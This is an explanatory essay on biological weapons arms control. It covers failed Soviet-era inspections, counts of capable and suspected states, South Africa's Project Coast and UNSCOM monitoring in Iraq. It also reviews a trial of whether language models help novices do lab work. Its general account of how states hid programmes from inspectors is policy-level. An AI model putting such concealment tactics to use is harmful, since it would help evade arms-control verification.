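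Talks on further visits soon stalled. Draft rules would have limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives beforehand. In April 1994 Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. When Russian officials did make a presentation in October, it fell well short of what Britain and the United States expected. No Western team ever entered the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks, while Kelly points to a lack of resolve on all sides. The exchanges ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US Secretary of State, which nobody answered. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

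### Would inspectors have caught it?

Each kind of evidence had a gap that another had to fill. A satellite photograph can show a building, a fence or a bunker, but not whether the people inside are making a vaccine or a weapon. Satellite images were more useful for planning visits, and analysts could compare them with what Pasechnik and Alibek said. The outbreak in Sverdlovsk gave investigators a place and a date, but only because of an accident, and they had to wait thirteen years to do their fieldwork. The defectors could explain what the work was for, which photographs and maps of cases could not show. But a government can dismiss a defector as a liar, and both men came from Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of the programme. The visits supported what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew and gave politicians stronger evidence than one man's word, though Kelly admits that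 they produced no "smoking gun".

Inspections would arguably have exposed the programme much earlier. The 1991 team had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and little experience of such work, and its hosts had months to prepare. It still came away convinced that the institutes had broken the treaty, because junior staff said things they were not supposed to and the official explanations were unconvincing. If inspectors had been returning since 1975, Biopreparat's managers would have had to keep false records consistent across some 40 sites for years. The Evans Medical case also supports inspections, because it shows that an innocent plant could clear itself.

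The visitors of 1991 saw through the deception, but they already knew what to look for, which weakens this argument. Pasechnik had told them which institutes mattered and what went on there. Without his information, an inspector at Obolensk would have seen what looked like an ordinary microbiology institute, with part of the building closed for quarantine, and might well have left satisfied. A standby plant would have been even harder to recognise.

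Kelly agrees in part with both sides. He writes that secret cheating is easy because the Convention has no verification, but he doubts that any inspection procedure devised so far could establish whether Russia has given up biological weapons for good. These views are compatible because inspections can make cheating harder and more expensive without ever proving that a large country has nothing hidden.

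Sverdlovsk probably best shows what the treaty lost by having no right of investigation. Meselson's group had to work from gravestones and widows' memories. A team that arrived within weeks could have examined patients and asked for the hospital records, but that team would still have needed to enter Compound 19 to learn the purpose of the work. The British draft of 1969 would not have helped much, because it too left suspicions that a state was making weapons to the Security Council. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) argue in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* that even the best verification techniques are of little use unless states have an accepted way to invoke them.

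Whether inspections would have exposed the programme depends heavily on what the inspectors could have demanded. Inspectors visiting on the 1991 terms, without a defector to guide them, would probably have missed it. Short-notice inspections that included military laboratories would have had a much better chance of finding it, but Moscow never agreed to those, even when it was weak and two major powers already knew what it had done.

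## How many states could make biological weapons, and how many have tried?

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but a government could attempt a far smaller one with equipment that vaccine makers and breweries routinely buy. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, estimated that more than 100 countries could develop at least crude biological weapons. Only three governments are firmly known to have run offensive programmes after the Convention entered into force in 1975: those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. At least seven others have been accused of doing so. Even if all the accusations are true, about nine in ten of the states that could have tried did not.

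### Measuring capability

No international body counts the states that could make biological weapons, and any count would depend on how effective the weapon had to be. Analysts instead use available records of things like laboratories, factories and prices, which are only indirect evidence of the ability to make a weapon.

High-containment laboratories are the easiest to count. The most secure kind, biosafety level 4, is for work on organisms that cause deadly diseases with no reliable treatment. The *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and colleagues, counted 69 that were open, under construction or planned, in 27 countries. Laboratories one level down are much more common. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) note that the number of high- and medium-containment laboratories is still growing, in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for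 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

A country with a level 4 laboratory has people who routinely handle dangerous organisms. But the containment protects the staff and the neighbours, and a government that cared less about either could manage without it, so the count of 27 countries is surely too low as a measure of capability. These laboratories also work with small samples, so having one is weak evidence that a country could produce anything in bulk. Nor does having one show intent, since Switzerland and Sweden both do and nobody seriously suspects either of wanting a weapon.

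Counting the countries that use fermentation, the growing of microbes in vats, gives a much higher number. Almost every country has a brewery or dairy that uses it, and many have firms that make antibiotics or animal feed the same way. Several dozen countries make vaccines for people or livestock. A vaccine plant is stronger evidence of weapons capability than a brewery or dairy, because its staff may grow a disease-causing organism in quantity and keep it pure. But a vaccine maker has no reason to learn how to turn the organism into a weapon or deliver it to a target, steps that took the old military programmes years.

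Reading and making DNA have both become much cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing (reading) one human genome cost about 100 million dollars in 2001 and about 500 dollars in 2022. The price of synthesis, or making DNA to order, has fallen from several dollars per letter of the genetic code around 2000 to less than ten cents. Specialist firms in North America, Europe and Asia ship synthetic DNA to customers elsewhere, so a country can use the technology without having its own synthesis company. Many of these firms check orders for dangerous sequences, though most countries do not legally require it.

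Cheaper DNA probably does more to widen the range of things a skilled team could make than to increase the number of states with a skilled team. The American programme before 1969 and most of the Soviet programme did not need synthetic DNA, because both relied mainly on organisms found in nature. The cost of sequencing never stopped a government from starting a programme.

Expertise has also moved outside government. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, Giordano (2025) notes that universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now do advanced work, and argues that somebody could assemble a once centralised capability from parts in several countries. Smith and colleagues report that export controls have come to cover more transfers, particularly of software and technical knowledge, as the biotechnology industry has become more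 international. National inventories do not include capabilities that a government can rent or download.

Given these indicators, the old estimate that more than 100 countries could make a crude biological weapon is plausible, and probably too low now. The indicators are much weaker evidence of how many could make a weapon that an army would want. That number might be a few dozen, but nobody has a good way to check.

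### Counting programmes

Counting the states that have tried is harder, because the evidence is secret and people disagree about what counts. The US State Department (2025), in its annual report to Congress on arms control compliance, defines a state programme as an effort, approved by the country's leadership, to acquire or keep biological agents for use or potential use as a weapon. Research for that purpose is enough, as is a factory built for it, so a state can have a programme without ever having filled a munition. Our World in Data's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* separately counts the countries that have pursued, possessed and used such weapons, which gives three different totals.

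The standard of proof affects the count even more. Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, collected experts' published lists, checked their sources, and concluded that eighteen of the countries named had never had a programme. Lists of suspects tend to grow because authors copy names from earlier lists, so an unsupported allegation can survive for decades. Counts can also leave out countries that belong in them. Georgia (2019), in *The Germy Paradox*, a blog history of state programmes, left out North Korea, and readers soon asked why.

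A teaching page from A.T. Still University, an American medical school, gives the year in which each of fifteen countries began a biological weapons programme, which allows a rough comparison of the years before and after the Convention. The page includes both admitted and alleged programmes, so some entries are more reliable than others.

| Period in which the programme began | Countries |
|---|---|
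| 1922 to 1943 | France, Soviet Union, Japan, Italy, Britain, Hungary, Canada, Germany, United States |
| 1948 to the 1960s | Israel, China, North Korea |
| 1975 to the mid-1980s | Iraq, Iran, South Africa |

Most of the decline in new programmes came long before the Convention took effect in 1975. Of the fifteen programmes, nine began in the two decades up to 1943, three in the three decades that followed, and three in 1975 or later. The Convention did not end the early programmes either. France's ended with the German occupation in 1940, those of Germany and Japan ended with defeat in 1945, and Britain and Canada gave theirs up in the years after the war. Nixon closed the American programme before the treaty opened for signature.

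The same dates support a better argument for the Convention. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 144 by the end of 1975, and over that time biology became far easier to learn and its tools far easier to buy. The rate of new programmes stayed low, and none on the list began after the 1980s, even though many more governments were able to start one. Something was holding governments back, although the dates alone don't show what it was.

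All of these counts omit undiscovered programmes. Western governments had no convincing evidence until 1989 of a Soviet programme with some 40 civilian sites. A programme with only a few dozen staff, like South Africa's, could stay hidden for much longer.

### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the Convention in 1975. In 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. The country was fighting in Angola, and its generals said they feared the Soviet-backed forces there would use chemical weapons. The best public history is *Project Coast*, a 2002 study by Chandré Gould and Peter Folb for the UN's disarmament research institute. It draws on testimony and documents that came out after apartheid ended.

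The biological work took place mainly at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria. The military set it up as a private contract research company, and some of its work was commercial. Biopreparat gave the Soviet programme the same kind of cover on a far larger scale. Roodeplaat's scientists supplied small amounts of toxins and bacteria to the security forces for killing individual opponents of the government. They also tried and failed to develop a way of secretly reducing fertility, which some of them understood to be for use on black South Africans. Gould and Folb found no sign that the programme had produced a biological weapon for the battlefield.

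President F. W. de Klerk wound the programme down in the early 1990s. American and British diplomats had learned enough by 1994 to press the government about it privately, but no state used the Convention's consultation or complaint procedures. The public learned the details only because police arrested Basson in 1997 for allegedly selling ecstasy and found trunks of programme documents at the home of one of his associates. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating the crimes of the apartheid years, held hearings on the programme in 1998. A judge acquitted Basson in 2002 of charges that included murder and fraud.

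South Africa ran Coast while it was a party to the treaty, so joining is not proof of good conduct. Coast also weakens the argument that states avoid biological weapons because armies find them useless, since South Africa's security services had a use for them that required neither large quantities nor predictable weather. Making a few doses of poison takes hardly any of the industry that the usual indicators measure, and inspectors looking for big fermenters would have found nothing wrong.

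### Who stands accused now

Only the United States publishes a regular assessment of other states' compliance. Arms Control Today reported that the edition covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms. The State Department's April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, lists four and makes a firm finding against only two. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists seven states as still under suspicion.

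| State | US report on 2002–2003 | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | US report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Named | Suspected | Concerns |
| Cuba | Named | Not listed | Not listed |
| Egypt | Not listed | Suspected | Not listed |
| Iran | Named | Suspected | Concerns |
| Israel | Not listed | Suspected | Not listed |
| North Korea | Named | Suspected | In violation |
| Russia | Named | Suspected | In violation |
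| Syria | Named | Suspected | Not listed |

Egypt, Israel and Syria are not parties to the Convention, which may be why a report on compliance leaves them out. Their absence from the report therefore doesn't show that they have no biological weapons programs.

The State Department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and still has an offensive programme. The public evidence is mostly about continuity and secrecy. Russia has never mentioned its Defence Ministry sites in its yearly reports to other parties, and has criminalised disclosing information about the Soviet programme. It is also spending millions of dollars renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on weapons. A country could do all of this for defence, but the department's report refers to further information at a higher classification. Readers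 who cannot see it have to decide how far to trust the agencies that have. Those agencies were right about the Soviet Union, but wrongly judged before the 2003 war that Iraq had revived its programme.

Russian officials reject the finding. When the 2021 edition appeared, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that it lacked conclusive evidence and amounted to "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Since 2022, Russia has claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a Russian newspaper report from 2026, says that the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions.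 It adds that Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, published material in June 2026 about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is legal under the Convention, so the existence of the laboratories would not by itself prove Russia's charge.

A newer accusation concerns the death of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, in an Arctic prison in February 2024. In the *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments said he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog, and accused Russia of violating both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. They argued that Russia was responsible because Navalny was in state custody, which gave the government the means and opportunity to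 poison him. Britain went further and said that Russia "has not renounced biological weapons", according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

Russia called the claims "absurd insinuations" in a note to the organisation that enforces the chemical treaty. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, Russia's representative also argued that the organisation could not consider the matter because epibatidine falls outside that treaty. If so, the case would belong under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no organisation to consider it. If the five governments are right about the poison, Russia made or retained a toxin for a hostile purpose, which Article I of the convention forbids in any quantity. That would still not be nearly enough to show that Russia has a large military programme.

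The State Department also finds that North Korea has a national offensive programme and is in violation of the Convention. North Korea joined in 1987 and has submitted only one yearly report, in 1990, which said it had nothing to declare. The department says the country can produce and genetically engineer biological agents and could probably deliver them by unconventional means. Outsiders can't visit, so most of this must come from intelligence, defectors and North Korean publications. The North Korean government denies having biological weapons. In 2015, after an American analyst argued that a pesticide institute near Pyongyang could produce anthrax, the government invited the entire US Congress to visit.

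The findings on China and Iran are weaker. The State Department is confident that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and says it has seen no evidence that China destroyed what it had. Its only claim about current work is that Chinese military medical institutes do toxin research with possible weapons uses. China has submitted a report every year since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme, and Chinese officials say the country never had one. If that is true, China can't show that it destroyed its stocks, because it had none.

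The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records that China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and that international inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections there by 2024. American accusations about Chinese chemical weapons have become milder in recent years, though the inspections may not be the reason. China has no similar way to answer the accusations about biological weapons.

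The State Department believes that Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research, and that it could use its medical and defensive work to produce agents if its leaders ordered it. The department does not know whether Iran's leaders have given an order to keep that option open, and it finds some of Iran's permitted research hard to distinguish from work that the treaty would ban. Iran denies seeking biological weapons, and has told other parties to the treaty that it has carried out some defensive studies but has no biodefence programme. It has submitted only two reports since 2011, and the United States says both were incomplete. Many countries with a good pharmaceutical industry have the same option to build a weapon, so Washington's suspicion depends on a judgement about Iran's leaders.

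### Has the ban itself held states back?

Richard Guthrie wrote in an August 2026 report for CBW Events that the Convention had a major part in stopping biological weapons from spreading. The way governments talk gives his view some support. No government openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to them, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. Even Russia denies the American charge and accuses the United States of the same thing, which only makes sense if the charge is shameful. Giordano thinks the treaty is badly out of date but still writes that its norm "matters immensely".

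Public statements are weak evidence, though. Gorbachev denied the Soviet programme while his Politburo was discussing how to hide it. The norm did not stop the Soviet Union or South Africa, both parties to the Convention, and if the State Department is right, it has not stopped North Korea either. Guthrie's claim is about the many governments that never started a programme, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the Convention. Records of a minister rejecting a proposed programme on legal grounds would settle some cases, but governments rarely publish such records.

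Chemical weapons are probably the closest comparison. They too are cheap and depend on ordinary industry, but states could legally own them until 1997. After the chemical treaty came into force that year and required declarations, eight states eventually admitted to having stockpiles, including India, South Korea and Albania. That is more than twice the number firmly known to have had biological programmes after 1975. The comparison supports Guthrie, but only slightly. Generals had always thought gas more useful than germs. Inspectors have also examined chemical stocks more thoroughly than anyone has examined biological ones, so some of the difference may come from undercounting biological programmes.

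### Low value and better weapons

American officials in 1969 thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and many armies seem to have agreed. Most countries also have no enemy against whom such a weapon would help. This is a good explanation for why a country like Brazil or Denmark has no programme, and it would have applied even without a treaty.

The idea that biological weapons have little military value explains the states that did try to build them much less well than those that did not. The Soviet leadership put tens of thousands of people to work on weapons that Washington thought were nearly worthless. Iraq built a programme during and after a long war with Iran. South Africa wanted poisons for its secret services. Military value depends on who is fighting and what they want to do, so a weapon can be useless to most armies and still attract the few governments that the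 others worry about most.

Some states may have forgone biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, a 2014 study by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, found that states seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were more likely to seek the other two kinds as well, but that they tended to lose interest in chemical and biological weapons after acquiring nuclear ones. Critics have attacked the data because some of the entries on chemical and biological weapons are based on little more than allegations. If such allegations are made mostly against states that already worry Washington for nuclear reasons, the data could show a link between seeking nuclear weapons and seeking the other kinds even if none exists.

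Having nuclear weapons explains the American decision to give up biological weapons well, but the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its biological programme, and South Africa built six nuclear bombs during the same decade as Project Coast. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and roughly another thirty are protected by an American alliance. The restraint of the remaining 150 or so countries must have some other cause.

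### Tacit knowledge

The price of equipment does not include the expertise needed to use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, focuses on this expertise in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She interviewed scientists from the old American and Soviet programmes and argues that much of what they knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Small changes in handling alter how living organisms behave. A technician may get a process to work for years without being able to explain exactly why, and a newcomer who follows the same instructions may fail.

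She also argues that organisation matters, because the skills belong to a team more than to any one person. A programme needs people with different specialities to work together for a long time and talk freely about what went wrong. When the Soviet authorities moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, they had the written procedures from the older military sites but still had to send experienced staff. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried for years in the early 1990s to make biological weapons and never produced one that worked.

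Secrecy makes all of this harder. Managers who are hiding a programme divide the work so that few people know the whole of it, and they can't recruit openly or ask outside experts for help. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the Convention may have hindered even the states that broke it, because the ban forced them to work in secret, which made them slower and less competent. A treaty without inspectors could have this effect as long as governments feared exposure.

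The weakness in Ouagrham-Gormley's account is that the need for tacit knowledge delays a programme but does not prevent one. The Soviet Union overcame this by spending heavily for decades. Germany, Japan and several dozen other countries now have excellent biologists and drug companies used to managing complicated teams, and could surely do the same. They evidently haven't tried, so a lack of skill can't be what holds them back. The account is most convincing about terrorists and about poor or badly run states, where a government might want the weapon and still fail to get it.

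Most governments probably had no use for biological weapons, and some that did probably failed for lack of skill. If so, the Convention would have mattered mainly for the few states that had both a motive and enough ability, and that the risk of disgrace might have deterred. This is a smaller claim than Guthrie's, but the achievement would still be important, because those states were the most likely to start a programme, and each new programme would have given neighbouring states a reason to follow.

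### Is AI lowering the skill barrier?

If practical skill is part of what limits these weapons, a machine that could teach it would matter more than cheaper DNA. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do very well on written tests of biology. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it successfully, and textbooks and written tests leave out tacit knowledge.

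In a randomised trial published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks represented skills needed to work with viruses. The team randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people in each group completed the core sequence of tasks.

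Only 5.2 per cent of the group with AI did, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it, or about four people against five. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The biggest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They also found signs that people with AI got further through the steps of a task before failing.

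These results are evidence against the view that any novice with a chatbot could do advanced virology by the summer of 2025. They don't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The partial results mostly suggest a modest benefit, and participants might have done better with more practice at questioning the models.

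A greater limit is that the participants used models from mid-2025, which several generations of more capable models have since replaced, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared yet. The trial also studied novices, whereas a state programme would employ trained biologists. They might gain less from AI because they already know more, or gain more because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The State Department thinks that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but it does not say how much difference they would make.

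AI companies have become more worried that their own products could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. By June 2026 Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

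These are companies' judgements of their own models, and a precaution against something that nobody can rule out is weaker evidence than a finding that it happens. But the concern about well-resourced attackers is more relevant to states than anything in the novice trial. Governments are uneasy too. According to CBW Events, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, chairman of the working group on strengthening the Convention, pointed at its August 2026 session to reports that AI had been used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that capabilities might be advancing faster than governments' collective ability to prevent their misuse.

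## Can inspectors tell a weapons programme from ordinary biology?

Most of the laboratories and factories that could serve a biological weapons programme are not part of one, so inspectors would spend nearly all their time at legitimate sites. Few signs distinguish a weapons site, and a government can often remove them or explain them away. Government experts studied the problem in Geneva in 1992 and 1993, while UN inspectors were facing it in Iraq.

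Specialists still disagree about what verification of the Convention would mean. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked four of them and got varying answers. Anastasia Malygina, from Russia, reserved the word for methods that states have agreed on by consensus, and treated measures that only make governments more open as separate.

### Why the evidence is weak

An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare the uranium that came in with what went out and ask about any that is missing. This accounting is nearly impossible with microbes because they multiply. A government could destroy all but a small sample of its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards. Inspectors who find no stock therefore learn little about what the state could have a few months later.

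A weapons programme can also take over a civilian plant and its equipment. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's programme used a former protein factory and a plant that made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. An inspector who had visited either plant before the programme took it over would have been right to clear it.

Physical traces of weapons work may not last. Laboratories routinely sterilise their equipment, so a plant that has just cleaned every vessel may be hiding something or may simply be well run. Delay matters because it gives a site time to remove evidence. The Soviet authorities had months to prepare for the visits of 1991, and a few days might have been enough at some sites.

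Defensive research is harder still to judge, because it needs real agents and covers many of the same questions as offensive work. Secrecy and military control are grounds for suspicion, but governments also have a legitimate reason to keep defensive research secret, since the findings can show where their protection is weak.

According to a UNIDIR primer on verification (2023), inspectors can collect and analyse data fairly objectively, but the evidence of a breach will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments then have to make a political judgement, using intelligence as well as whatever the inspectors found.

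### What VEREX examined

In September 1991 the parties to the Convention set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The parties wanted to be able to determine whether a state was developing, producing, acquiring or keeping banned agents or weapons. Its final report, *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification* (1993), evaluates 21 measures. Inspectors could use 12 of them from outside a site, and the other nine required a visit.

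| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Off-site: information | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing between states; exchange visits by scientists |
| Off-site: reports by states | Declarations |
| Off-site: remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site: inspection near a site or of its records | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
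| On-site: visits by agreement | International arrangements for exchange visits |
| On-site: inspection | Interviewing; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| On-site: continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

The experts judged every measure by the same six criteria. Three were about effectiveness: how much good information the measure would provide, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. The other three were the people and equipment it needed, its financial, legal and safety implications, and its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets.

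VEREX rated satellites as unlikely to detect a violation, because microbiological work has few distinctive outward signs. It rated aircraft as unlikely to detect one too, though they might be able to tell permitted from banned activity at an open-air test site. Reading scientific publications was cheap, offended nobody and could reveal inconsistencies in a state's claims, but a government was unlikely to publish banned work.

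When VEREX's experts named measures to combine with others, they named declarations most often. They thought it unlikely that any state would declare a banned activity. But a declaration gives inspectors something to check, and a state arouses suspicion if it leaves out a site that others already know about.

They concluded that no single measure could reliably separate banned from permitted activity. They then tried five combinations, as examples and not as a proposed system. In general they assumed that the strengths and weaknesses of two measures would add up, and they looked for cases where the combination did better or worse than that. Some combinations gave inspectors more focused and better information, while others kept the old limitations or made them worse.

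One of the five combined interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing and sampling in a single visit. This might work because inspectors can check one finding against another. Suppose a plant claims to make animal vaccine. An auditor can compare its purchases with its sales, a second inspector can check whether the equipment suits the product, and a third can ask the staff about both. Managers hiding a weapons programme would need a false story that survives all of these checks, and a mistake in one would give the inspectors a question to ask in another.

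VEREX concluded overall that some of the measures would help to strengthen the Convention. This was useful to governments that wanted inspections, and they went on to negotiate a protocol. But the experts had to agree on every word, and their wording is cautious enough that a sceptic could accept it too. They said that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" and did not design a system. They also left a large problem unsolved, because many of the measures needed agreed lists of agents, with types and quantities, which they thought would be difficult to draw up. Article I of the Convention deliberately has no such lists.

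The group also heard about two trial inspections, one held by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and the other by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. That result was encouraging for industry, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could catch a host who was cheating.

### The arithmetic of inspection

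In a paper on method for VEREX, India, the Netherlands and Sweden suggested judging measures by their sensitivity and specificity, terms better known from medical testing. Sensitivity is the chance that a measure detects a violation, and specificity is the chance that it raises no alarm when there is no violation. In the report's summary, the experts mostly used words such as "low" instead of numbers.

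Suppose that one site in a country belongs to a weapons programme. Inspections flag 90 per cent of guilty sites (the sensitivity) and 5 per cent of innocent ones (a specificity of 95 per cent). If inspectors visit all N sites once, the chance that a flagged site is guilty is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05 × (N − 1)). The last row of the table is based instead on 200 visits a year to sites chosen at random.

| Invented example | 100 sites | 10,000 sites |
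|---|---|---|
| Guilty sites flagged, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Innocent sites flagged, on average | About 5 | About 500 |
| Chance that a flagged site is guilty | About 15% | About 0.2% |
| Chance that 200 visits a year flag the guilty site within ten years | Over 99% | About 17% |

The inspectors are equally good in both columns, but with 10,000 sites, only one of them guilty, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Coverage is also lower. Two hundred visits a year reach 2 per cent of the sites, so the violator has a 1.8 per cent chance of being flagged each year and an 83 per cent chance of escaping for ten years in a row. Over those ten years the inspectors would also flag about 100 innocent sites, so even if they flagged the guilty one, they would still have to pick it out from the others.

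Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before they flag a site. Suppose they then flagged only one innocent site in 1,000 but, as a result, caught only half of the guilty ones. If one site in 10,000 were guilty, a flagged site would still have only about a 5 per cent chance of being guilty. A second inspection helps if it can go wrong for different reasons from the first, which is the practical case for VEREX's combinations. An innocent plant that looked suspicious because its vessels were unusually large will look just as suspicious next time, so the second team needs a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records.

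Intelligence changes the figures far more. If satellite images, trade records and defectors narrowed the search to 50 sites that included the guilty one, a single round of 50 visits would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging it. About one flagged site in four would be guilty. If a defector's account put the chance that a particular institute was guilty at 50 per cent, a flag there would raise it to about 95 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to about 10 per cent. But targeted visits depend on the tip being right and, unlike random visits, they amount to an accusation.

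The size of the programme matters too. If 40 of the 10,000 sites were guilty, roughly the number of civilian sites in the Soviet programme, 200 random visits a year would have about an even chance of flagging at least one of them in the first year and would almost certainly flag one within ten years. More than nine in ten flagged sites would still be innocent. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can enter every site and that guilty sites are not especially well disguised, and neither was true of the Soviet Union. Even so, random inspections would threaten a programme like Biopreparat much more than one like South Africa's, which had one main laboratory.

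### The test in Iraq

Iraq's defeat in 1991 led to the only case of international monitoring for biological weapons. The UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq had to fully disclose its past programmes and update its declarations on dual-use activities every six months. Few governments would accept such terms unless they had lost a war, and Iraq also badly wanted the Council to lift economic sanctions and an oil embargo.

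The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995) describes the biological monitoring in Iraq once it was fully running. The monitoring covered 79 sites, including 35 research and university sites, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and eight diagnostic laboratories. Inspectors knew of only five that had played a significant part in the weapons programme. A team based in Baghdad made most of its visits without notice. Inspectors kept an inventory of dual-use equipment, and Iraq had to notify them before moving or modifying any of it. They also monitored three of the sites with 22 cameras.

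The team made over 150 visits in about six months, a rate of nearly four per site per year. Monitoring 10,000 sites as closely would take almost 40,000 visits a year. Even in Iraq, inspectors had to choose what to concentrate on. Tucker (1996) explains that the UN agencies studied what Iraq could make for itself, including the vessels for growing microbes, to find the chokepoints where monitoring would be most useful. The United Nations also said in an earlier report in the same series, issued in April 1995, that no single element of the system could give confidence on its own.

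Even with these powers, inspectors did not learn the truth quickly. From 1991 Iraq maintained that it had only ever had a defensive research programme of ten people. According to CBW Events, a report in the spring of 1994 concluded that UNSCOM already knew everything about Iraq's biological activities, and that anything new would be a technical omission or oversight.

That autumn, UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, this strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made protein for animal feed. Inspectors then made further visits and interviewed more than 50 Iraqi staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

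Laboratories grow microbes on a nutrient called growth medium, which inspectors could count because it does not multiply as microbes do. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack. The monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20 tonnes for diagnosis, but the types and amounts did not suit diagnostic work in Iraqi hospitals and pointed to industrial-scale production. The design of some equipment at Al Hakam also didn't fit Iraq's claim that the plant made animal feed.

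On 1 July 1995, more than four years after the Council had imposed its terms, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme but still denied putting any agent into a weapon. The evidence about growth medium was probably the main reason, but sanctions also mattered. In May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to deal with the biological question if Iraq received assurances on its other weapons and saw a prospect of relief from sanctions.

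Then, on 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left for Jordan. He had been in charge of the banned programmes for long periods, and the Iraqi government presumably expected him to tell the UN what he knew and wanted to speak first. Ten days after he left, Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted earlier that month and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding the information. On 20 August inspectors took possession of a large cache of documents.

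The inspectors had therefore established that the programme existed before anyone defected, and the defection revealed how far it had gone. Taylor recalled the following year, in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, that its extent surprised many people. The defection also showed that inspectors could be overconfident about weapons that are easier to count. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM had reported in June that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical and missile programmes and saw no pattern of concealment in the remaining gaps. By October it had concluded that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and lied about it.

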